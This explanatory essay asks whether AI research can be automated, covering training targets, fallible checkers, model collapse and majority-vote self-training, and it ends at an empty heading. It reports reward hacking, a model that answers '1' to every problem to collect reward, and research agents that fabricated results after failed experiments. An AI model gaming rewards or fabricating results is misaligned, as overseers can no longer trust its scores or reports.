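# Can AI research be automated? What self-improving systems need in the way of right answers

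## How a learning system gets its target, and what the claim says

In machine learning, a procedure adjusts a program using examples or rewards until it does its job well, instead of engineers writing out what it should do. The program is called a model, and the adjusting is called training. The best-known models are large language models, which produce text and computer code one small piece at a time, and the companies that build them increasingly use them to build their successors. Anthropic, the American maker of the model Claude, stated in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Huamani and Ortutay reported for the Associated Press in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that the company meant Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction, with people still supervising.

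The hope and fear that such help will compound go back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, he argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

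One objection to this picture is that a system cannot improve itself unless something outside it separates right answers from wrong ones. Training moves a model towards a target, and a model left alone seems to have no target better than what it already produces. The objection has versions of very different strength, and evidence that refutes one version can leave another standing.

### Improving, self-improving, recursively self-improving

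A system is improving if an outside observer sees its performance keep rising. An improving system is self-improving if its own outputs shape what it learns next, as when a model trains on answers it wrote. Both definitions come from *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), a position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher.

Recursive self-improvement requires more than self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the usual meaning of the term to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom it means expanding a system's capacity to improve, not only its performance on tasks. A model that gets better at arithmetic by training on its own checked sums is self-improving. The loop becomes recursive only if the better model is also better at producing the next improvement, for example because it now writes more useful exercises. (Schaul uses "recursive"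 more narrowly, for systems whose outputs can serve directly as their inputs.) *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers together, and doesn't have to be one program rewriting its own code. The same work warns that a growing share of AI in the research doesn't prove that the loop is recursive.

Researchers disagree about how much outside help a system can have and still count as self-improving. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, allow separate verifiers and even teacher models, as long as the loop runs without continuous human supervision. Pickering (2026), in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, calls today's practice assisted development, because people still choose the objectives and validate the data outside the model. The disagreement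 over whether self-improvement exists is partly about this definition, which is one reason to ask where each system's right answers came from.

### How training adjusts a model

For example, a model might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by a single adjustable number, w, which starts at 3. A journey of 2 kilometres cost 10 dollars, so the target is 10. The model predicts 6, so the error is 4. The training procedure then adds to w the error times the distance times a small step size, here 0.1, which is a standard update for reducing the squared error. This raises w by 0.8 to 3.8, and the model now predicts 7.60 dollars. After another update it predicts 8.56. Further updates bring w close to 5 and the prediction close to 10.

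This arithmetic doesn't check whether the target is right. If a clerk had typed 4 instead of 10, the same steps would have moved w down towards 2. If the target is the model's own prediction, 6, the error is zero and w doesn't change. Similarly, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a language model that perfectly learns to reproduce its predecessor's outputs only recreates that predecessor. Imperfect copying changes the model, but nothing makes the change an improvement, and over many generations it can lead to the degradation known as model collapse.

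A large language model has billions of adjustable numbers in place of one. The cycle of prediction, target, error and update is the same.

### Where targets come from

The simplest source of a target is a person. In the standard example, given in The Conversation's *Teaching machines to teach themselves*, people show a machine pictures of cats and dogs and tell it whether it guessed right. Language model developers do something similar in instruction tuning, which the Belfer Center defines as training on many examples of tasks and correct responses.

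Most of a language model's training uses no labeller. The model reads a text up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, a word or part of one), and the target is the word that actually comes next. The error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word, which is about 2.3 if it gave 10% and about 1.6 if it gave 20%. The answer therefore comes from whoever wrote the text, and what they wrote may be false. Schaul grants that this signal is grounded in real data, but considers it a poor match for what users later want from a model and no guide beyond the data.

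Human preferences come closer to what users want. People compare two answers and pick the better one, and developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices so that training can continue without asking a person each time. According to Schaul, live human judgement tracks human wishes by definition but requires people throughout training. Using a reward model removes that need, but the trained model can learn to exploit the reward model.

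The fourth source is a checker that returns a reward. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates it with a school problem in which Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total. The model writes several answers and a program compares each with 72. If only the first of four answers matches, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. A common method, group-relative policy optimisation, subtracts the average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.7 for the right answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, these adjusted values are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. For program code, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, short programs that run the code and compare its results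 with the expected ones.

Someone or something had to produce the 72 and the tests. The essay looked for the sources of such answers and tests in the technical reports of several openly released models. Qwen-3's developers used larger models to curate reference answers and human annotators to assess them. For Olmo-3's coding exercises, another AI model wrote the problem, solution and test together, and the developers kept the cases in which the solution passed. In the board game Go, the rules alone are enough. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and learned from the final results of games against itself, without human examples of good moves.

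### What a fallible checker does

Few checkers are perfect. How good one must be follows from a short calculation.

Let a model answer some question many times, and let p be the share of right answers. A checker accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b. Out of all answers, a share p × a is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p) × b is wrong and accepted. Now discard the rest and retrain the model until it answers in the proportions found among the accepted answers. Its new odds of being right, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, are

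(p × a) / ((1 − p) × b) = old odds × (a / b).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b. Suppose a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and the model starts with 50% of its answers right. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are right. Out of the next 100, it accepts an average of 67.5 right answers and 7.5 wrong ones, which raises the share to 90% and the odds from 3 to 9, after starting at 1.

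If a equals b, the odds of a right answer don't change. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers doesn't help if it also accepts 90% of wrong ones. If a is below b, the model gets worse. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.6, its share of right answers falls from 50% to 33% after one round and to 20% after two. A checker can reject most right answers and still work very well. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.02, it raises the model's share of right answers from 50% to 91% in one round, although it discards 89 of every 100 answers.

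Under this rule, a model that never finds the right answer stays at zero however good the checker is, because multiplying zero odds by any number gives zero. A model that finds it once in a hundred tries reaches 45% after four rounds at a/b = 3. The limit applies to each question separately, so a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half gains nothing from filtering, even though its 50% average matches that of the model in the example.

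Reinforcement learning updates a model in small steps instead of retraining it on filtered data, but the same comparison determines whether the model gets better or worse. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this for group-relative policy optimisation. In their equations, the sign of a − b determines whether the share of wrong answers shrinks, stays the same or grows, and the size of a − b affects only the speed. They then trained a small language model to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards by known amounts. Accuracy on problems outside the training set switched from rising to falling at the predicted boundary. Their equations also have the same limit, that a model with no chance of producing a right answer never gains one.

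Other measurements roughly fit. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tabulates the best test score reached under 25 combinations of checker errors. The score was 0.892 with both kinds of error at 5%, and 0.869 with both at 30%. The lowest score, 0.781, came with both at 50%, which is the case a = b. Nearly every figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in the table mean little. The more useful finding is that scores fell only slightly under moderate checker error.

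### Score gaming

The calculation treats all wrong answers alike, but a checker may reject ordinary mistakes and still accept one trick every time. If we split the wrong answers in the earlier example this way, the model starts with 50% right answers (accepted at 0.9), 49% ordinary mistakes (accepted at 0.3) and 1% answers that use a trick the checker always accepts. After five rounds about 96% of its answers are right, and the checker seems to work. But the ratio of trick answers to right answers grows by a factor of 1/0.9 in every round. Accuracy falls to 86% by the twentieth round and 42% by the fortieth. Over the same forty rounds, the share of answers that the checker accepts rises from 61% to 96%.

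This is score gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the score rises without an improvement in what it should measure. Selection is enough to cause it, without any intention to cheat. In terms of the rule, b rose as the surviving mistakes became the ones that the checker could not detect, and once b passed a, the model began to get worse. Rad and colleagues likewise note that the two rates may drift during training, so their result gives only the direction of change at each moment. Schaul says the most common pitfall for a system that must supply its own feedback is a reward function that becomes exploitable over time, since reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour but cannot correct the feedback itself. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, a set of problems that developers keep out of training and tuning.

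A checker with holes does not always lead to score gaming. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on test suites that kept their natural gaps. On average the suites still separated right answers from wrong ones, wrong answers did not increase, and the loss on held-out problems stayed within a margin fixed in advance. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the gaps went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain predictable tasks. A harmless-looking average error rate can hide this.

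### Three forms of the claim

The labels form of the claim is that improvement needs labelled correct answers. A weaker, related assumption, which Yang and colleagues describe as widely held, is that more and better data, especially data curated by human experts, makes stronger models. *Recursive Self-Improvement* comes close to the strict version. It concludes that reliable improvement takes an exact verifier and a specific task, and adds that a human annotator, or a stronger model that once relied on humans, usually wrote the answer or the test. The labels form is false as a general law, because AlphaZero, that essay's own example, had the rules of a game and no labelled moves. It is more accurate as a description of how companies have trained language models so far.

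The external-signal form of the claim is weaker. It requires only some information about correctness that cannot be computed from the current model alone, such as a proof checker's verdict, an experimental result or a customer's complaint. Zenil and colleagues argue for a version of this. They write that a loop in which one family of models supplies the proposals, the targets and the judgements may score ever higher simply by becoming more consistent with itself, and that to improve it needs some channel through which its current model "can be proved wrong". They do not require that the channel be human. *Without human intelligence model collapse* (2026) does require human intelligence, though apparently only to set and maintain the standards, not for each improvement.

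Schaul's paper is often the best place to see what the external-signal form implies, because it argues that a closed system, one with no inputs from the world, can in principle master any capability if it meets three conditions. Its feedback must be informative and stay aligned with what an outside observer wants, it must keep generating a broad enough range of experience, and it must have enough computing power and memory. The first two conditions correspond to the two halves of the rule above, since aligned feedback keeps a above b and broad experience makes the right answer turn up at all.

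Schaul's example is a sealed system that contains a model, a proof checker and a stock of mathematical statements. The model earns a point for each new proof the checker accepts, adds useful intermediate results to the stock, and works towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Schaul wrote. The checker's verdicts come from inside the system but outside the model, so the example contradicts only the view that the signal must come from people or the physical world. Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, and judges that no current way of training language models has a feedback mechanism good enough for the general case.

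Processing data cannot add information about the outside world that the data did not contain. Zenil and colleagues accept this theorem from information theory but do not rest their case against closed systems on it, because a learner with limited computing power has never extracted everything in its data, and a better search can extract more. A model might still be able to check its own answers. If it recognises right answers more often than it mistakes wrong ones for right, then a exceeds b, and the rule predicts improvement with no external signal. Majority voting among a model's own answers is one way to attempt this. Theory does not determine a and b for a self-grading model, so they have to be measured.

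In its research-score form, the claim is that automated research needs a reliable score for the quality of research. The strength of this claim depends on what AI research consists of. In a typical project, someone chooses a question, frames a hypothesis, designs experiments, writes and runs code, and interprets the results. Software engineering is a large part of the work, according to *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a study by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) lists engineering, creating datasets and optimising a defined metric among the things AI can already do, and identifies whole projects from start to finish as the obvious gap. Most of the listed activities come with a test or a number to score them by, but choosing a question does not.

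Salvaggio uses this difference to argue that training against automatic checks explains the recent gains in coding and mathematics, and that those gains do not show that models have advanced in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects automated researchers confined to a data centre to have trouble telling whether they are improving a skill at all if they cannot observe the real thing. Reed's example is SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to real software, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* also denies that AI judges, human preferences or simulated research worlds will be enough for tasks that are hard to verify.

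Existing systems also support the claim. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) counted 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 of them relied on an exact check, a simulation or the reproduction of a known result. The pattern held when they allowed for how capable models already were in each field. But a count like this cannot distinguish what is impossible from what researchers have found too expensive to try, because fields with checkable answers are cheaper to work in.

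Some studies have tried to build a score for research. *MLR-Bench* (2025), a set of 201 open-ended research tasks, includes an AI judge that agrees with human reviewers about as closely as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but agreement doesn't measure a or b, since two reviewers can both accept a bad paper. The same study found that agents whose experiments had failed tended to fabricate results, which is hard to detect from the finished paper. *TastyBench toward measuring research taste in LLM* tried to score the choice of ideas, using how quickly 38 reinforcement learning papers had gathered citations as its ground truth. Citations come late, and they reflect attention as well as merit. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) think that part of the difficulty is deciding what deserves evaluation in the first place, which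 a stronger verifier does not help with.

The best reply to the research-score form disputes how much follows from its premise, not the premise itself. According to *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, many of the tasks that take up a researcher's time do have clear labels or reward functions, and for the others a company can record its own researchers working at their computers and train models to imitate them. Research could then go much faster without a score for whole projects, while people still chose the questions and judged the results.

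## A model trained only on its own output

The external-signal form of the claim is easiest to examine when there is no external signal. Developers collect a batch of a model's answers and refit the model to give answers in the same proportions, without labeling, filtering or adding anything. They then repeat this with the refitted model.

Suppose the model has only one question to answer and gets it right half the time. In each round the developers draw 100 answers and set p, the model's probability of a right answer, to the share of right answers among the 100. The first batch will rarely contain exactly 50 right answers. The standard deviation of the share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, so 46 or 54 right answers would be ordinary. If the batch contains 54, p becomes 0.54 and the number of right answers in the next batch varies around 54. The expected change in p is zero in every round,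 so p has no tendency to return to 0.5 or to rise towards 1.

Gains and losses balance on average, so the expected share of right answers stays at 50% however many rounds follow. But variety falls on average. It can be measured by 2p(1 − p), the chance that two answers from the model differ, where p is the share of right answers. This is 0.5 at the start and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. Each round of sampling adds p(1 − p)/100 to the expected value of p², which lowers expected variety by 2p(1 − p)/100, or 1% of its current value. After 100 rounds, expected variety is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.18. Eventually the model gives the same answer every time, and that answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

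Population geneticists call the same process drift. A gene variant with no effect on survival can take over a small population, or vanish from it, through luck in who has offspring. Learning requires right answers to gain on wrong ones on average. Here they don't, because the developers accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, which is the case a = b from the previous section.

Drift can look like progress because it makes a model's answers more consistent. Suppose a model starts with an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. Training on its own output will eventually make it always right on about 800 of them and always wrong on about 200. Its average score will be about the same, but its answers will be perfectly consistent, so anyone who mistook consistency for knowledge would conclude that it had improved.

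Larger batches slow the loss of variety. One round with a batch of N answers removes 1/N of the expected variety. *On Solomonoff Induction in Large Language Models and the Limits of Self-Improving* (Zenil, 2026) derives this formula for any number of possible answers. With batches of 100, half the variety is gone after 69 rounds, and with batches of 10,000 that takes about 6,900. If the batch starts at 100 and doubles every round, the expected loss never exceeds about 2%, but the model still learns nothing. Rare answers are the most likely to disappear. An answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from a batch of 100, and if it is absent, the model never gives it again.

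### Collapse in real models, and what prevents it

Trained models degrade in a similar way. Researchers at Toronto, Oxford, Cambridge, Edinburgh and Imperial College London did the early work on model collapse. The University of Toronto's *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn* compares the effect to photocopying a photocopy. The researchers worried that as AI-generated text spreads on the web, new models will increasingly learn from the output of older ones.

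*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024 with Ilia Shumailov as first author, describes an experiment with a small language model. The researchers trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting the text of real articles. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data, the models deteriorated only slightly.

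Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that it is odd to assume the old data is thrown away every round, since human writing stays on the web when AI writing arrives. They trained successive generations of models for text, images and molecules, and found that errors grew when synthetic data replaced the earlier data but stayed under control when it was added to them. For linear regression, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if the data is replaced, but stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error if the data accumulates.

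The two-answer example shows why. If the developers keep the original 100 answers and every later batch, and refit the model to the whole pool each time, the second batch makes up half of the pool and the tenth only a tenth. Chance variation in each new batch therefore affects the model less than the one before. All the later rounds together remove about 0.6% of the expected variety, even though the original answers' share of the pool shrinks toward zero.

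Preventing collapse is easier than producing improvement, however. Suppose a tenth of each batch comes from people, who are right 80% of the time, and the rest from a model that starts at 50%. The expected gap between them starts at 30 percentage points and shrinks by a tenth each round. The model reaches about 70% after ten rounds and nearly 80% after fifty, then stays near 80% because the human answers it learns from are only that accurate.

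Filtering can raise that ceiling because it can keep answers that are better than their source's average. A filter or corrector can get its information from sources other than human labels. In *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, Nate Gillman and colleagues (2024) used a physics simulator to correct a model's synthetic human movements before training on them. The model avoided collapse even with as much synthetic data as real data.

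Language models can also filter training data. Yang and colleagues describe FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings of educational value. Training on these pages instead of unfiltered ones raised scores by 12% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 24% on ARC, a set of school science questions. This is good evidence that a model can select useful training data, but much weaker evidence that it can improve by training on its own writing, because the pages came from the web and not from the model that rated them.

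### Zenil's theorem and its correction

In a paper that first appeared in January 2026, Hector Zenil of King's College London used model collapse to make a general argument against an intelligence explosion. The paper's title and central claim have since changed.

In the early version, P is the distribution of outside data, which stands for the truth, and Q is the distribution of the model's current output. The data for the next round are a mixture,

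αP + (1 − α)Q,

where α is the share of outside data. The next model is the one that fits this mixture best, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Ordinary next-word training minimises the same quantity. Zenil reasoned that a system which improves itself with ever less outside help is one in which α falls towards zero.

Two things then go wrong. With α at zero and batches of limited size, the model loses variety every round, as in the two-answer example. The model's picture of the truth also wanders. If μ is the average of its outputs, the average after the next round is

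(1 − α) × μ + α × (true average) + noise.

At α = 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the error that has built up. At α = 0, the errors from successive batches add up, and the average follows a random walk with no tendency to return. Zenil extended the argument to groups of models that train on their pooled output, where the models reinforce any errors they share.

The argument assumes that training only matches a distribution and doesn't reward being right, that each batch of data replaces the previous ones, that nobody selects among the model's outputs, that the noise doesn't die away, and that the share of outside data shrinks to zero. Many real methods break at least one of these assumptions. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* lists AlphaZero's games against itself, reinforcement learning with unit tests or proof checkers, training on the output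 of a stronger model, and synthetic data that has passed a verifier. Keeping old data alongside new data is another exception.

Zenil acknowledged most of this, writing that the results "do not prove that all forms of recursive self-improvement collapse". A remark in the same text nevertheless extended the impossibility to every system whose ground truth is not encoded in a formal, executable environment, on the grounds that learned reward models collapse too and that models exploit fixed proxies. Both dangers are real, but the theorem's equations include neither a reward model nor a proxy, so the theorem can't show that either danger is unavoidable.

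The latest version withdraws the claim that a vanishing share of outside data is enough to cause collapse. Zenil gives a counterexample in which the outside share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4 and so on, while the batches grow from 4 examples to 9 to 16. The share goes to zero, yet the expected number of outside examples per batch rises from 2 to 3 to 4. After t rounds, the remaining fraction of the model's original error is on average 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, or 1/(t + 1). Sampling noise also shrinks to zero as the batches grow, so the model converges on the truth. If the share instead halves every round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, about 29% of the original error remains permanently.

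The amount of outside data can therefore matter more than its percentage. In the two-answer example, an average of one outside answer per round, drawn from an evenly split source, keeps the expected variety at about two thirds of its starting level in the long run, whether the batch size is 100 or a million. The January conclusion still holds when the batch size is fixed, because the number of outside examples then shrinks toward zero along with their share.

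Zenil also dropped the claim that the paper's proposed remedy, a search for short programs that could have generated the data, escapes the information-theoretic limit on what processing data can add. The paper still argues that when a model is repeatedly trained only to match its own output, nothing in that process favours better answers. This claim is much narrower than the January one, and the two-answer example supports it.

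### An experiment with hidden rules

Zenil tested the thesis on 48 hidden rules that each generated a sequence of zeros and ones, for example by repeating a pattern. The learner had a catalogue of 11,250 such rules. It received eight digits of a sequence, picked a rule that fitted them, and then received one more digit in each of 14 rounds.

Three versions of the loop differed only in where that digit came from. In closed self-training, it came from the learner's currently preferred rule. With random checks, it came from the true rule at a randomly chosen position. With active checks, it came from the true rule at the position where the learner's leading candidate rules disagreed most. Zenil then measured how well each learner predicted 64 further digits, where guessing would score about 0.5.

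| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on further digits | Rules identified exactly | Average rounds to identify the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's own prediction | 0.538 | 1 of 48 | 14.69 |
| The true rule, random position | 0.990 | 42 of 48 | 7.25 |
| The true rule, position chosen by the learner | 1.000 | 48 of 48 | 5.04 |

The averages in the last column count a rule that the learner never identified as 15 rounds.

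The closed loop could hardly have done better, because a rule always agrees with its own predictions and so they can never show that it is wrong. All three learners agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted in every round, so this agreement could not show which ones were improving. A rough count also explains the active learner's speed. If the rules divide evenly, eight digits narrow 11,250 candidates to about 44, and each well-chosen digit after that halves what is left, so five or six more should be enough.

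The setting is very favourable to outside checks because they are never wrong, the true rule is always in the catalogue, and the learner chooses from a list instead of adjusting a neural network. The experiment shows that a system can agree with itself completely and make no progress. It does not estimate how many checks a language model would need or how accurate they would have to be. Zenil lists misleading initial assumptions and equal computing budgets among the conditions still to be tested. The closed learner also stagnated rather than collapsed.

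Another experiment in the same paper suggests that predictions can improve without new data. Zenil held the evidence fixed at 16 digits and let the learner consider longer and longer rules, and its predictions improved. With the largest search, a learner that averaged the predictions of all the rules fitting the digits reached an accuracy of 0.748, against 0.544 for a small neural network trained on the same digits. The extra computation found structure already implicit in the digits. But the learner also had help, because Zenil had built the catalogue of rules to include the right answer.

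### Whether mathematics rules out self-improvement

Popular accounts of the theorem left out most of its conditions. A blog post quoted by Web Directions said the paper "formally proves that recursive self-improvement in LLMs is mathematically impossible". Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026) concluded that models need constant training on external, human-generated data to prevent collapse. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar case without the mathematics, predicting that coherence, meaning and truth will degenerate in models that lack human supervision.

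The theorem supports none of these conclusions as they stand. A model that nobody retrains keeps its abilities, although its knowledge of the world goes out of date. One reader pointed out under Hackaday's article that if a round of training makes a model worse, its developers can go back to the saved copy. Zenil also doesn't require the correction to come from people, so a system can detect its errors with very little human help.

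Web Directions overstates the opposite case in calling the closed loop "a system nobody is building". Developers do not set out to build one, but they train on web text that includes unlabelled AI writing, and they use models to write and judge training examples. Each of these practices brings training closer to a closed loop, by an amount that depends on what else goes into the training. The theorem describes the fully closed loop, and it gives developers a reason to measure how much independent correction remains.

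The most important case for the external-signal form of the claim is a model that selects among its own answers, for example by majority vote. Zenil's equations describe a model that copies everything, so they can't show whether this works. *Recursive Improvement* (Kellogg, 2025) reports on a model that kept getting better this way.

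## A model that grades its own answers

A model can compare its answers with each other even when no one has supplied the correct ones. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) treated a model's most common answer to each maths problem as correct and trained the model on it. For several hundred training steps, its scores rose about as fast as they would have with the correct answers, but in some runs they then collapsed.

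The method needs problems but no solutions. In each step, the model writes 32 answers to each of 16 problems. A program finds the most common final answer to each problem, then gives a reward of 1 to every answer that matches it and 0 to the rest. An ordinary reinforcement learning update uses these rewards to train the model, and the updated model writes the answers in the next step.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Shafayat and colleagues trained it on three sets of problems, and for each set they also trained a copy on the true answers. They tested the models on competition problems that were not in the training sets. With all three sets, the vote-trained model's peak score was about twice the original model's. With two of them, it matched the peak score of the model trained on true answers. The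 third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 mostly harder problems. When trained on it, the vote-trained model peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the other model's final score, then got worse while the other model kept improving.

### What five votes can do

Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p, independently each time. If it answers five times, the majority is right when at least three answers are, which has probability

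10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a majority vote is correct, for any number of votes. With five votes, each correct with probability p = 0.6, the majority is correct about 68% of the time (0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, for three, four and five correct votes). At p = 0.4, it is correct about 32% of the time. Retraining the model to give the majority answer as often as the vote produced it would therefore raise its accuracy to 68% on problems it had solved 60% of the time, and lower it to 32% on problems it had solved 40% of the time. If the model had equal numbers of both, its average would stay at 50%.

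If the developers repeat this, the model's chance of getting the first problem right rises from 68% to 81% and then 95%, while its chance on the second falls from 32% to 19% and then 5%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows more generally that training on vote rewards pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. The model's overall accuracy therefore improves if its most likely answer is right on most problems. If it starts with a 60% chance of being right on 70% of the problems and a 40% chance on the rest, its overall accuracy rises from 54% to about 70%.

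Voting works better when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose the model still gives the right answer 40% of the time, but its mistakes are split evenly among six wrong answers, at 10% each. The right answer can now win with two votes out of five instead of three, if the other three votes all differ. With ties broken at random, it wins about 60% of the time instead of 32%. With enough votes, it almost always wins.

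Maths problems often fit this description, because there are many ways to get a number wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model that answered each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a standard test set, 64 times. The answers that came up often were mostly right, and the rare ones were mostly wrong. Answers of middling frequency were unreliable and were a main source of wrong rewards.

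### Errors that cancel between problems

The calculation so far treats every problem separately, but a language model uses the same adjustable numbers for all of them. Each training step adds up the adjustments from a batch of problems, so a wrong label on one problem competes with the right labels on the others.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how this works in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. In the first batch of their main experiment, the majority was wrong on 76 of 256 problems. In a simplified picture, each of the 180 right labels pushes the model one unit in the same direction, towards better mathematics, for a total of 180 units. If the 76 wrong labels push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and add up to only about √76, or 9 units. The measurements resembled this picture, in that the errors had almost no direction in common. The update from the whole batch made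 right answers more likely on 82% of the 76 problems with wrong labels.

Systematic errors do far more damage than random ones. Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards for a batch and compared the resulting update with the correct one. They used a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated direction and negative values a partly opposite one. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the value at about 1. When they reversed the same share by taking rewards from the longest right answers and giving them to the shortest wrong ones, the value fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% this way lowered it to −0.13.

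Because what the model learns on one problem affects its answers to others, vote training can even correct a wrong majority. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, which were not used in training, the majority was wrong on 66 at first. After 20 steps of vote training, it was right on 13 of those, about three times as many as fresh samples from an unchanged model would produce. Over all 500 problems, vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-answer majority from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. Wilson and colleagues can't fully explain this gap, since the two updates had almost the same direction at each step they examined. The training runs were short and used a single model.

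### The collapse

After 1,200 steps on the DAPO problems, Shafayat and colleagues' model ended every response with the answer 1, whatever the question, along with incoherent text. Its reward had jumped just as its test scores fell. The reward measures agreement among the model's own answers, so a model that always answers 1 gets full reward without doing any mathematics, which is a clear case of score gaming. Because every problem shares this error, it doesn't cancel across a batch.

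*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an odder example from a model trained on science questions by voting. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. That answer earned the full reward because all the model's other attempts also ended in 0. A model learns nothing from attempts that all earn the same reward, so voting can't correct the error.

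In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the accuracy of the voted labels fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. When the researchers removed the wrong labels, which they could identify only by using true answers, training stayed stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three other Qwen models. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every internal reward they tried, and concluded that the timing depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices.

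The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with their true answers, and stopped training when the model's score on them peaked. Scores on all the other tests peaked at nearly the same step. This method needs very few labels, and none of them is used to update the model directly. But they determine which version of the model is kept, so they are an external signal in the sense used here.

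Other remedies don't require true answers during training. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answer to each problem as a fixed label, which stabilised training at a similar level of performance. They also trained a model on only the third of the problems where the original model's answers agreed most. It didn't collapse in three passes through this easier set, and it performed about as well as a model trained with true answers on all the problems. The researchers warn that it might still collapse with longer training, and its reward was already close to the maximum, which left little to learn from. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole spread of a model's answers and penalises overconfident ones, instead of assuming the majority answer is correct.

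Training on a very small set of problems is also fairly safe. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it soon settled on one answer for each problem, which it gave nearly every time, and its accuracy held up. They suspect that the model's answers to each problem stopped disagreeing, which left it nothing more to learn from, before it could learn to give the same answer to every problem.

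### Confidence as a reward

A model's confidence can also serve as its reward. A method called INTUITOR rewards responses for self-certainty, which is higher when the model's next-word probabilities are further from equal. He et al. define self-certainty as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the model's own distribution.

With a vocabulary of only two words, probabilities of 50% and 50% would score 0, 90% and 10% would score 0.51, and 99% and 1% would score 1.61. The score depends only on the model's probabilities, not on whether the answer is correct, so it helps only to the extent that the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

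This makes self-certainty a riskier signal than a majority vote. A vote departs from the true reward only on problems where the majority is wrong, whereas a confidence reward favours a particular style of answer on every problem. On the scale used for the reversed rewards, Wilson and colleagues measured 0.997 for majority voting and 0.90 for INTUITOR on the same responses from one Qwen model. Correcting for response length raised INTUITOR's figure to 0.97. On two models from Meta's Llama family, its corrected figure was 0.76 to 0.79.

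### A model's verdict on its own work

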